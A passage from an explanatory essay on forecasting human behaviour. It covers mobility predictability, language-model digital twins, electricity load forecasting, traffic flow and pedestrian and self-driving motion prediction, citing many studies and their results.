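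They first estimated the entropy S of each user's sequence of locations, taking account of the order in which the user visited them. The typical value was 0.8 bits an hour, the same uncertainty as a choice between 2^0.8, or about 1.74, equally likely places. They then used Fano's inequality to convert entropy into Π, the largest share of hours for which any predictor could name the right place:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

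N is the number of places the person visits. The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term adds the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 places the person is at when the guess is wrong. With 64 places and 0.8 bits, Π is about 0.93.

This is an upper limit that no predictor is guaranteed to reach. The estimate also required some extrapolation, because the typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours. But the main reason for caution is that most of the predictability comes from routine. Guessing that people will be wherever they most often are at that hour of the week, which a level-1 table with 168 entries per person can do, was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night.

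Much of the rest comes from people staying in one place. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study of students' phones. At a similar resolution in time and space, predicting that people would not move was right 88% of the time, compared with an upper limit of 95.5%. This prediction is more accurate over shorter intervals, because almost nobody changes location from one second to the next.

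When Ikanovic and Mollgaard asked instead where people would go next, regardless of when they left, the ceiling fell to 71%. Guessing that each person would go where they had most often gone from their current place was right only 40% of the time. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, obtained almost the same figures from the same Copenhagen study. They also found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before, which a table of past visits cannot predict.

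The entropy method may set its ceiling too high. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of estimating the ceiling, using people's check-ins at places in New York and Tokyo. In tests with varying amounts of added noise, the entropy estimate consistently exceeded the accuracy of the best of three predictors, by an average of 44 percentage points. In a wider comparison that included GPS data, an estimate based on how often similar histories led to different places came within about two points of the best algorithm's accuracy.

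However, that closer estimate applies only to predictions made from the history used to calculate it. Adding the time of day and the type of place raised one predictor's accuracy in New York from 36% to about 40%, and adding a copy of someone's diary would presumably raise it much further.

The results for movement and for life outcomes are therefore consistent. Lundberg and colleagues expected prediction to work better over very short periods, or when an outcome's earlier value predicts its later value well. Both conditions hold for someone's location an hour from now, but neither helped much in predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead. A richer model of a person's goals would be most useful for predicting departures from routine, which also tend to be the hardest to foresee from the data.

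### Language models that imitate individuals

Most of these predictors learned about people only from the dataset they were given. A language model can also use patterns learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which might help it predict individuals better.

In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They took a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026). Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models, including on some tasks outside its training data (*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026).

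Pirolli (2025) accepts in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur outperformed the specialised models, but argues that it models behaviour and not cognition. That would be a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but it may not matter for forecasting.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar kinds of experiment, if training could make richer adjustments to the smaller model. Larger models still did better on unfamiliar experiments. In familiar experiments, the remaining error therefore does not come from having too few parameters, and some of it may be randomness in people's choices.

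Predicting choices in an experiment is still different from predicting how a particular person will differ from everyone else. In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that those twins achieved 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers and their twins matched 68%, the relative accuracy would be 85%.

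Peng and colleagues then ran a broader test with different twins, each built from a person's answers to over 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and the correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank different people on the same question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
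|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed information hardly improved accuracy over the 14 demographic facts, but it did help rank people. Suppose two people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both gives an average error of one point, and so does predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions ranks them correctly.

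Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can score higher on that measure by knowing which answers are generally popular. The correlation in the table compares different people's answers to the same question, so it better tests whether a model has captured what is particular to each person.

The twins' group averages were not reliable either. They missed the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. Errors about individuals did not fully cancel across the group because the twins shared a base model and its biases. For example, their answers were more favourable to hiring by algorithm and showed more factual knowledge than those of their human counterparts. Like a shock common to all households, a bias common to all the twins does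 not average out as more are added.

The main results come from GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have appeared since. Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but no version exceeded a correlation of 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because of its older base model or the format of the questions. Better models may well reduce the learning error, but they cannot recover facts about a person that 500 answers do not contain or imply.

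### When noise is the right treatment

An ambulance service in a city of a million people might forecast 400 emergency calls for tomorrow. If residents decide independently whether to call, the standard deviation is 20. The service can treat their decisions as noise around a rate that depends on the weekday and season, if several conditions hold.

People's decisions can be treated as noise only if many people make them and no single person or institution accounts for much of the total. If a hospital closes a ward and calls ambulances for 60 patients, that one decision adds three standard deviations to the number of calls, so the ambulance service would benefit from asking the hospital about its plans.

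With so many people, the correlation must also be very weak. A correlation of one in a million between residents' decisions would double the variance of the total. The forecast should therefore include anything foreseeable that affects many residents at once, such as a heatwave or a street festival.

The forecast horizon must be short enough for the present rate to persist. Tomorrow's residents will be nearly the same people with nearly the same health and habits, which will not be true in ten years. The rules must also be stable. If the city starts charging for ambulances, the service will need at least a response function relating calls to price, because the old rate describes what people did when calling was free. Fixed rules can themselves determine much of the outcome, as economists have found in simulated markets whose traders bid at random.

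When one of these conditions fails, the service may still be unable to predict the decisions responsible. For example, its records might contain no sign of a coming mass poisoning at a wedding. The service can only treat such events as noise, but its noise model should then allow for rare, very large totals, which a Poisson distribution around 400 does not.

Finally, the target must be an aggregate. If the service wanted to know which residents would call tomorrow, it would mainly have to predict the private circumstances that cancelled out in the total. Any record that revealed those circumstances, such as a prescription or a private message, would then improve the prediction.

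## Electricity demand

On an ordinary day, electricity demand meets most of the conditions for treating people's decisions as noise. Millions of households share a national grid, very few users are large enough to noticeably affect total demand on their own, and many forecasts cover only the next day. Storage is expensive, so grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. They plan for this using a forecast of the next day's *load*, the total power users will draw at each hour.

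### How a day-ahead forecast works

A typical forecasting formula appears in de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They fit it separately for each hour of the day:

load = D + γ·T + f₁(time of year) + f₂(latest load) + f₃(load a week earlier) + α·t + error

D is a constant for the day of the week, T is a smoothed temperature, f₁, f₂ and f₃ are curves fitted to past data, and α·t is a slow trend. Many forecasters add a term for public holidays. To forecast Tuesday, a program puts Tuesday's date, the weather forecast and the past loads into all 24 formulas, and the 24 results form the load curve.

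Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has long used a similar method. According to NESO's *Balancing Programme Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025), its older tool forecasts demand at a few characteristic points of the day, fills in the half-hours between them using a similar past day, and subtracts the expected output of small wind and solar generators. In 2025 NESO added a transformer neural network trained on about five years of data. Its inputs are the last seven days of regional demand, past and forecast weather, a solar forecast, the date and time, and any special events. The model produces a new forecast for the next 48 hours every 30 minutes.

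Day-ahead forecasts of grid demand are usually accurate to within a few per cent. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ElecLoad*, compared 15 research models by their total absolute hourly error as a share of total demand. The lowest day-ahead errors were 2.4% for a grid in the central United States, 3.1% for PJM, a large grid in the east, and 4.0% for Texas. For data from London households, the lowest error was 42%.

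We would expect this difference if most household decisions cancel out. If a million households each had an error of 42% and the errors were independent, the error for their total would be about 0.04%. The remaining error of a few per cent must therefore come mostly from influences that many users share, or from large users such as factories.

None of the inputs describes an individual. One of the models de Vilmarest and Goude used for a region of about a million people was a neural network with only 25 hidden units, too few to model each resident separately. But the constants for the days of the week are a simple model of human behaviour, like the weekday and weekend numbers for the Fremont Bridge.

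Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, show that the calendar terms stand in for how many people are at work. They built an index of this number using data from Orange, a mobile network with 30–40% of the French market. After they removed the effect of temperature, demand rose with the index. Working days, Saturdays and Sundays fell on different parts of the same curve, which holidays also followed. Of the possible inputs, temperature added the most, followed by the work index and then the time of year. Similar indices for tourists and residents had no significant effect on national demand.

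The calendar terms largely substitute for the share of people at work. They work well as long as the date reliably predicts that share.

### Kettles at half-time

Some events prompt millions of people to use electricity at once, at times the calendar does not mark. In Britain, many television viewers wait for a break before they put the kettle on, and the grid operator calls the resulting surge in demand a TV pick-up. The record is 2,800 MW, set in 1990 after England missed a penalty in the shootout of their World Cup semi-final against West Germany. NESO (2026) compares this to switching on more than a million kettles at once.

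Households boiling kettles independently of each other could not produce such a surge. If 20 million households each had a 1% chance of running a 2.5 kW kettle at any given moment, their kettles would use 500 MW on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 MW. The surge happens because the broadcast is a common shock that leads many households to boil their kettles at the same time.

National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, published *It's coming ohm* before the Euro 2020 football final. It attributes pick-ups in electricity demand to people making tea, opening the fridge and flushing the toilet at the same time. Forecasters therefore send the control room a daily notice of expected pick-ups. During the lockdowns, when more people were at home, the operator said in *The 'lockdown effect' on TV viewing habits and the electricity grid* that its forecasting team would examine the television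 schedules closely. With enough warning, the control room can keep power stations in reserve or release water through hydroelectric turbines.

A schedule gives the time of a break but not the size of the surge in demand. When England beat Germany at Euro 2020, demand rose by 1.6 GW at full time, although the operator's best guess had been 900 MW, according to nen.press. In the next match, against Ukraine, the surge fell from 960 MW at half-time to 450 MW at full time because viewers stopped watching once the result was clear. In July 2026, the largest jump during England's match against Norway was 612 MW, according to RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day*. It came just before extra time, in a break that no schedule could have listed in advance.

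To predict these surges better, forecasters would need to know how many people are watching and how a close score affects when they leave their seats. This requires only a response function for the audience.

An episode of the soap opera *EastEnders* caused a 2,290 MW surge in electricity demand in 2001, but NESO expected about 600 MW for each England or Scotland group match in 2026. National Grid ESO attributed the decline in these surges to on-demand and internet viewing, which means that viewers no longer all finish a programme at the same time. People presumably still make tea, but fewer of them make it at the same time, so their individual decisions cancel out more in total demand.

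### The lockdowns of 2020

The lockdowns changed daily routines for months, whereas a television surge ends within minutes. In Boston, demand on a normal March weekday peaked in the morning and evening, but on a comparable day in March 2020 it was nearly flat, with a small peak in the early evening. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) report in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that California's grid operator overestimated demand by 5.39% in April 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier. By then people had been at home for over a month, and the operator had adjusted its forecasts by hand.

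Chen and colleagues tested whether data on people's movements would help. They trained neural networks to forecast demand in 12 regions of the United States and Europe, then tested them on the first half of May 2020. The movement data came from Google and Apple and included visits to workplaces and shops and requests for driving directions. These are the average errors across the 12 regions:

| Model | Average error |
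|---|---|
| Trained on 2018–2019 | 11.4% |
| Retrained on February–April 2020 | 11.3% |
| Retrained, with movement data | 5.4% |
| The same, with regions sharing part of one network | 3.1% |

Forecast errors before the pandemic were typically 2–4%. Retraining alone hardly helped on average, because ten weeks of data were too few for the network to learn the new pattern. Adding movement data halved the error, and pooling the regions brought it back to about its normal level. Chen and colleagues' main result, an error almost four times smaller, combines both improvements. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that movement data reduced the error by less, 25–40%, or 2–4 percentage points.

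The original networks made larger errors on weekdays than at weekends, which suggests that they were mainly wrong about the working day. Some forecasters had already tried treating every day as a weekend, with limited success. The movement data worked better because they measured how far each region had departed from its usual routine, though they contained no information about why people stayed at home.

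### Adapting without an explanation

A forecaster can also adapt without any new information about people. In early 2021, entrants in a competition had to predict hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead in an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. They were allowed to use only the calendar, the weather and past load. De Vilmarest and Goude won with an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of the load.

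Their main idea was to let the formula's coefficients change over time:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + random change
loadₜ = θₜ·xₜ + error

Here xₜ is the list of inputs and θₜ the list of their coefficients. After each day, a *Kalman filter* compares the forecast with the actual load and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. If the assumed random changes in the coefficients are large, the filter adapts quickly but also reacts more to noise. A linear model with coefficients fixed before 2020 had an average error of 22.8 MW in the competition period, compared with 11.2 MW with rapidly changing coefficients.

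De Vilmarest and Goude combined many such models, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes the third-place entry, which also combined statistical models. One of the winners' models used a crude idea about behaviour, treating every day as a Saturday. The winners also noticed that demand on 5 February had been unusually low for three years running, so they lowered that day's forecast, by about 3.8% at midday. They guessed that it might be a public holiday, but they didn't need to know the reason to make the correction.

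This is good evidence that a forecaster can track a change in behaviour without a theory of it. However, the test took place about ten months after the first lockdowns, when past load already reflected much of the change. On the first morning of a lockdown, a Kalman filter has no lockdown data to adjust to, even though anyone who heard the announcement knows that offices will be empty.

The French energy crisis allows a more direct comparison between adaptation and information about people. In the winter of 2022–23, after the government had asked people to save energy, demand was 10.6% lower than expected from the temperature and time of year. A fixed model had an average error of 3.5%. Adaptive models, combined in a similar way to the competition winners', reduced the error to 1.8%, and Doumèche and colleagues' phone data reduced it further, to 1.6%. Adaptation therefore accounted for most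 of the improvement, but the phone data still helped.

### What the news adds

News reports might reveal human influences that neither the calendar nor past load captures. *News and Load* (Bai, Camal and Michiorri, 2023) tested this with over 80,000 BBC news items. It added numerical measures of the text, such as how often particular words appeared each day, to a forecast of British demand based on past load, temperature and the calendar. Adding counts of words in headlines reduced the typical error by about 3.5%.

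Even this small gain may overstate the value of news. The test year ran from June 2020 to May 2021, and the useful words included "coronavirus", so the text may have partly made up for a model that adapted slowly. A follow-up, *Electricity Demand Forecasting through Natural Language Processing with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), reported a gain of 3%, but news about Covid helped little once the model had a memory of past load. The first study also selected the words "Andy" and "Murray", the name of a tennis player, perhaps by coincidence.

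Bai and colleagues report a larger gain of about 8% for Northern Ireland. But five very different kinds of text feature, including a single measure of how subjective the news was, produced almost the same improvement. If the content of the news were responsible, some features should have helped much more than others.

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of events, such as weather alerts and notices about the power system. For PJM, removing these descriptions raised the average error from 3.13% to 3.51%. The descriptions helped most when several relevant events coincided, but on days without events the model did slightly better without them. They also reduced the error, from 3.83% to 3.26%, on days when the only events described were ones the researchers had classed as irrelevant to demand. Unless that classification was wrong, part of the benefit cannot come from information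 about the events.

If errors are normally distributed, as in the invented town, the logarithm of the ratio between the typical errors before and after roughly measures the remaining predictive pressure. The table uses root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight than the averages above do.

| Information added | Typical error before | Typical error after | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
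| Calendar, Britain | 2,938 MW | 2,801 MW | 0.05 |
| Headline words, Britain | 2,801 MW | 2,702 MW | 0.04 |
| Event descriptions, PJM | 4.37% | 3.86% | 0.12 |
| Phone data, France | 1.40 GW | 1.16 GW | 0.19 |

Adding the calendar improves predictions only slightly because the model already had past load, which contains much of the weekly pattern. The largest improvement comes from measuring how many people are at work. All four rows concern the behaviour of whole populations or events that affect them, so they give no reason to model anyone's beliefs.

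### Fewer and larger decisions

Rooftop solar panels mostly make electricity demand harder to measure. NESO calculates demand from metered generation, which leaves out almost all solar panels, so on a sunny day people seem to use less electricity than they do. NESO corrects for this with estimates based on about 25,000 solar installations. The number of panels changes over months or years as people decide to install them, but their output changes from hour to hour with the clouds. A day-ahead forecaster therefore needs better weather forecasts more than a better model of the owners.

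Electric cars can behave like any other household load if their owners plug them in at different times. Suppose a city has 100,000 electric cars that each charge at 7 kW, and each has a 10% chance of charging at a given moment. Their total demand would average 70 MW, with a standard deviation of less than 1 MW. If a supplier then offered cheap electricity from midnight and 60,000 of the cars started charging at that time, demand would jump by 420 MW. Each owner would still choose when to charge, but the supplier's choice of midnight would affect total demand far more than any one owner's habits.

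Automation can concentrate decisions further. If one company's software controls the chargers, changing a single setting could move the whole surge to 2 a.m. The same is true of heat pumps and home batteries that respond to prices. Software may be easier to predict than people if the forecaster knows its rules, and much harder otherwise. In its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), NESO expects its forecast errors, measured in megawatts, to grow up to 2030 and beyond, partly because consumers are becoming more flexible and responsive to prices. Wind and solar power will also add to the errors.

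Data centres are the clearest case of electricity demand depending on a few large decisions instead of many small ones. If a data centre draws 500 MW and has a 10% chance of moving its work to another country tomorrow, that possibility alone gives its demand a standard deviation of 150 MW, compared with 1 MW for the million independent households in the earlier example. There are too few similar data centres for their decisions to average out, so the forecaster would gain a great deal from knowing the company's plans, electricity contracts and reasons for moving work.

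Here a more detailed model of human decisions could start to improve electricity forecasts. The forecasting model doesn't have to include one, though, because an operator can ask a large customer what it intends to do. NESO plans to exchange more data with energy suppliers and with companies that control groups of devices. If a data centre simply reduces its load whenever the price passes a known threshold, a function relating its load to price is enough, even though it describes one company instead of a population.

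## Road traffic and pedestrians

A simple model of human behaviour works well for forecasting traffic on a road network, which combines the decisions of thousands of drivers. A self-driving car approaching a crossing may have to predict a single person. A simple model sometimes works surprisingly well for this too, but not when the person has to decide whether to step into the road.

### Traffic as a fluid

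In 1955 the mathematicians James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham compared traffic on long crowded roads to floods in long rivers. Paul Richards reached much the same model a year later. It ignores individual cars and describes each point on a road by its density k, in vehicles per kilometre, and its flow q, in vehicles per hour. Between junctions cars neither appear nor vanish, so the number on any stretch changes only by the difference between those entering and those leaving:

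∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0

Here t is time and x is distance along the road. The equation holds for water as well as for cars. Drivers come in through a second assumption, that flow depends only on density. Suppose that in one lane everyone drives at 100 km/h until there are 20 vehicles per kilometre, and that flow then falls steadily to zero at 120 per kilometre, when the lane is full of stationary cars:

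q = 100k, for k up to 20
q = 20·(120 − k), for k from 20 to 120

The lane can therefore carry at most 2,000 vehicles an hour. Now suppose 1,500 an hour are using it, at a density of 15, when an accident lets only 1,000 an hour past. Behind the accident the density rises to 70 and cars crawl at about 14 km/h. Cars must leave the free traffic as fast as they join the queue, so the boundary between the two moves at

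(1,000 − 1,500) / (70 − 15) ≈ −9 km/h

The minus sign means that the tail of the queue moves backwards. After half an hour the queue is 4.5 km long. If the road then clears, cars drive off from the front at 2,000 an hour, and the front moves back at 20 km/h. The front catches the tail after 25 minutes, so the last drivers to get stuck are more than 8 km from the accident.

The model predicts all this without representing anyone's destination. It represents human behaviour in the falling part of the curve, which is equivalent to a following-distance rule in which each driver takes up 8.3 metres of road plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. This rule is a response function, level 2 on the ladder. If rain makes drivers leave 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the lane's capacity falls to about 1,565 vehicles an hour.

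The basic model cannot explain jams that form without any obstacle, because a small disturbance never grows in it. On real roads, one driver brakes, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and cars far behind may have to stop. Models that include reaction times can reproduce these jams, still without representing what any driver wants.

### When no driver gains by switching

The fluid model takes the number of cars entering a road as given, but on a network that number depends on which routes people choose. In the imaginary city, the closure of the Old Bridge leaves 10,000 drivers with the New Bridge and the tunnel. Suppose that with x drivers on the bridge and y in the tunnel, the journeys take

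New Bridge: 5 + x/200 minutes
Tunnel: 20 + y/500 minutes

The level-5 forecast for the first Monday split the 5,000 displaced drivers evenly between the two routes, which puts 5,500 drivers on the bridge and 4,500 in the tunnel. The bridge then takes 32.5 minutes and the tunnel 29. Drivers who notice the difference will switch to the tunnel until 5,000 use each route and both take 30 minutes. At that point nobody can save time by switching, a condition that the British transport analyst John Wardrop set out in 1952.

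A forecaster who assumes Wardrop equilibrium does not have to model what drivers believe about one another. The forecaster assumes only that drivers want to save time and have had long enough to correct their beliefs through experience. Drivers do not have to cooperate to reach this equilibrium. The average journey would be shorter, at 29.2 minutes, if fewer drivers, about 3,930, used the bridge, but then any driver in the tunnel could save over seven minutes by switching back to the bridge.

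The equilibrium assumption is poor on the first morning of a closure, when drivers are still guessing. It also ignores drivers' preferences between routes. Before the closure, 2,000 drivers used the tunnel although it took four minutes longer than the New Bridge, which could not happen under strict equilibrium. Planners therefore often combine equilibrium with a logit model of the kind McFadden used for BART.

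### Forecasts from road sensors

Forecasting traffic speeds for the next hour does not require working out people's routes, because detectors in the road already register the result of their choices. Researchers often test forecasters on speeds from 207 detectors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The usual baseline, a historical average, predicts each detector's mean speed for the same five-minute slot of the week. It is a level-1 table with 2,016 entries per detector.

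Bohra and Vijay (2026), in *ST-GFM*, compared this table with neural networks that receive the past hour's speeds, the time and the day. They scored every method with the same code. These are the average errors in miles per hour:

| Forecast | Los Angeles, 15 min | Los Angeles, 60 min | Bay Area, 15 min | Bay Area, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays as it is | 3.56 | 5.15 | 1.30 | 2.17 |
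| Historical average | 4.19 | 4.19 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| STAEformer (2023 network) | 2.55 | 3.21 | 1.26 | 1.81 |
| ST-GFM (2026 network) | 2.55 | 3.10 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

For forecasts an hour ahead, the newest network's error is 26% lower than the historical average's in Los Angeles and 40% lower in the Bay Area. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls a well-made historical average surprisingly hard to beat, which seems too generous at this horizon. But the historical average's error does not grow with the horizon, while the other methods' errors do, so it would probably match the network's accuracy for forecasts several hours ahead.

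The networks' advantage comes mostly from knowing the current state of the traffic. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, fitted a linear formula to each detector's last twelve readings, with no information from neighbouring detectors. Adding the time of day reduced the error by 8–9% for speeds and by 20–22% on four datasets of traffic flow. It helped more with flow probably because flow measures how many people are travelling, whereas speed hardly changes until a road fills up. With the time of day included, the formula performed within about 15–35% of the neural networks.

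None of these inputs describes what drivers intend. Even HINTS, which attributes part of the leftover variation to a "human factor", uses only the readings. Bohra and Vijay note that the largest errors mostly come from rare incidents that suddenly slow the traffic. Detector readings don't show these incidents in advance, so a forecaster can only treat them as noise.

### Pedestrians who keep walking

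One might expect a forecast for a single pedestrian to need a far richer human model. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found otherwise. Their constant-velocity model takes a pedestrian's last observed step and repeats it:

position after n steps = current position + n × last step

They tested the constant velocity model on videos of 1,950 pedestrians on campuses and in walking zones. They gave each method 3.2 seconds of a person's path and had it predict the next 4.8. The *average displacement error* is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over those 4.8 seconds, and the *final displacement error* is the distance at the end. The constant velocity model had an average error of 0.39 metres and a final error of 0.83. Two of the best neural networks of the time had average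 errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres, and final errors of 0.91 and 0.94.

Part of the explanation is that the networks had learned which way people usually walked in the training scenes. Most people in those scenes walked across the picture, but in one test scene most walked up or down it. When the researchers trained the networks on relative movements and randomly rotated the paths, one network's average error in that test scene fell from 1.59 metres to 0.30. Cutting the pedestrian's history to a single step did not make the predictions worse.

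In the most relevant experiment, two networks received the true future paths of each pedestrian's twelve nearest neighbours. Their average errors rose slightly, from 0.41 and 0.42 metres to 0.44, although the paths should have helped a great deal if people often changed course to avoid one another. Extra information cannot make the best possible forecast worse, so the networks must have used it badly. The result still suggests that interactions rarely change a path much in these scenes, but it does not prove that they carry no information.

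A constant-velocity model does not reach even level 1, since it would treat a rolling suitcase the same way as a pedestrian. It works because people who are walking have usually already decided where to go, and their direction reflects that decision. Their intention matters, but a predictor that has their last step gains little from representing the intention separately.

Whether later networks do better than constant velocity depends on how researchers score them. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five networks on the same scenes. When each could make only one prediction, none beat constant velocity, which had an average error of 0.52 metres against 0.555 for the best network. (Constant velocity's error was lower in the earlier study, at 0.39 metres, probably because that study also counted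 shorter predictions.) When each network could make 20 predictions and only the closest counted, the best network's error fell to 0.233 metres.

A predictor can do well on this best-of-20 score by covering what people might do. At a fork, a network that draws one path to the left and one to the right will score well without identifying which way the person wants to go. The networks have continued to improve on this measure. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2025 network with an error of 0.20 metres, against 0.47 for constant velocity with random variations. A hand-written model in which people repel one another like charged particles did much worse, at 1.06 metres, so adding social behaviour does not automatically help.

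The networks lose much of their lead in unfamiliar places. One network's error was 55% lower than randomised constant velocity's on the usual scenes, but only 11% lower on drone footage from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write and refine short prediction programs, which beat the tested networks on the drone footage. In one of these programs, ten of the 20 predictions extend the person's recent movement, five curve, two slow down, and only three account for anyone else.

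### Stepping off the kerb

A prediction method can have a low average error and still fail in the cases that matter most to a driver. Uhlemann and colleagues show an example in which every method fails when a pedestrian changes between standing and walking. They note that such changes are frequent in traffic.

Suppose 100 people are standing at a kerb and one is about to step out and walk at 1.4 metres per second. A constant-velocity model predicts that all 100 will stay where they are. After 4.8 seconds, it is wrong by 6.7 metres for that one person and right about the other 99. Its average final error is under 7 centimetres, which would be a very good benchmark result.

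Log loss has a similar weakness. A predictor that always gives a 1% chance of stepping out could gain at most 0.056 nats per person by learning who will do so. Log loss therefore rewards it little for learning signs of intention, such as a glance at the traffic, even though missing one could kill somebody. If developers trained the predictor on equal numbers of people who step out and people who stay, the possible gain would rise to 0.693 nats. How much a predictor learns about intentions therefore depends partly on how its developers choose the examples.

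Researchers can also score the dangerous cases separately. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) tests models on predicting whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) counts the predictions with an average error of more than a metre. One network's average error was 21% lower than another's, and it made 70% fewer of these large errors.

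Intentions also take time to affect where people are. If a driver starts braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car is 1.5 centimetres behind where it would have been at constant velocity after a tenth of a second, and 24 metres behind after four seconds. Accordingly, *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that assuming constant velocity gave better predictions than a neural predictor 0.1 seconds ahead in every simulated setting it tried. At real intersections, *PRISA* (2026) found that constant velocity was still competitive over 2.4 seconds, since most traffic goes straight. It nonetheless used a neural network to assess risk, because assessing risk requires probabilities for several possible paths.

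### Predicting eight road users at once

Self-driving cars have to look further ahead. At the self-driving company Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 447,000 hours of human driving. From five seconds of movement, a map and the traffic lights, each model predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together. If S is the scene, the probability of all their moves is

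P(all moves | S) = Πₜ Πₘ P(move of road user m at step t | everyone's moves before t, S)

Each road user's move depends on everyone's earlier moves, so a model can learn that a driver will brake just after a pedestrian steps out. Training minimises log loss on these moves.

The researchers trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. As they used more computing power for training, the loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power cut it by about the same proportion. The average displacement error of the closest of 12 predicted paths also fell. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports similar gains from larger models on Waymo's public data.

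Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to drive a car in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also became rarer as training compute increased, so models that predicted people better also tended to drive better.

A power law plus a constant fitted the loss better, which suggests the loss may be approaching a floor. That floor might come from the part of people's decisions that the inputs do not reveal, since the inputs give each person's position, size and motion but not where they are looking. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that the limited dataset and its overlapping examples contribute to it.

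At the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning. If so, predicting how road users will move over 11 seconds may require a much narrower model of people than predicting what they write. The falling loss alone is not enough to determine whether that model includes intentions.

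### When the forecaster's own car is in the scene

Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge into a dense lane where every gap is too short. If it assumes the other cars will keep a constant velocity, it will predict that no gap will open and wait at the end of the slip road. A human driver would edge over and expect someone to brake. Perhaps drivers brake 5% of the time unprompted and 80% of the time when a car edges over. The self-driving car then needs the 80% figure, because it has to forecast how drivers will respond to its own action.

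Recordings are a poor test of such forecasts because a recorded driver cannot brake for the test car. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tests predictors inside a driving simulator but keeps other road users on their recorded paths to make the comparison fair. Other simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each driver's acceleration from the driver's speed and the gap to the car in front. The formula describes how a single driver responds, and it misses much of how people give way.

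*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with simulated drivers learned from data, which may, for example, adjust a turn to avoid a conflict. It retested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that assumes other road users keep their velocity. On randomly chosen scenes, the planner's score barely changed, from 91.64 to 90.62 out of 100. On hard scenes it fell from 75.19 to 67.33, still well above the 55.71 scored by UrbanDriver, a planner that learned by imitating people. Ignoring other people's reactions therefore lowers performance only slightly in ordinary traffic and more in difficult situations.

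Learned planners have since caught up, at least in the older simulations. *CaRL* (2025) describes the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed both against recorded traffic and against drivers who follow the formula. The planner learned from rewards for its own driving, so a car can learn to cope with other drivers' reactions without separately forecasting them.

Reactions seem to matter most where road users are close together. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained a car's predictor in simulations where some of the other road users responded to the car. Compared with training on recordings, this reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on a standard driving dataset and by up to 79.5% in dense scenes. Some of the gain may have come from letting the car practise recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings also do not allow.

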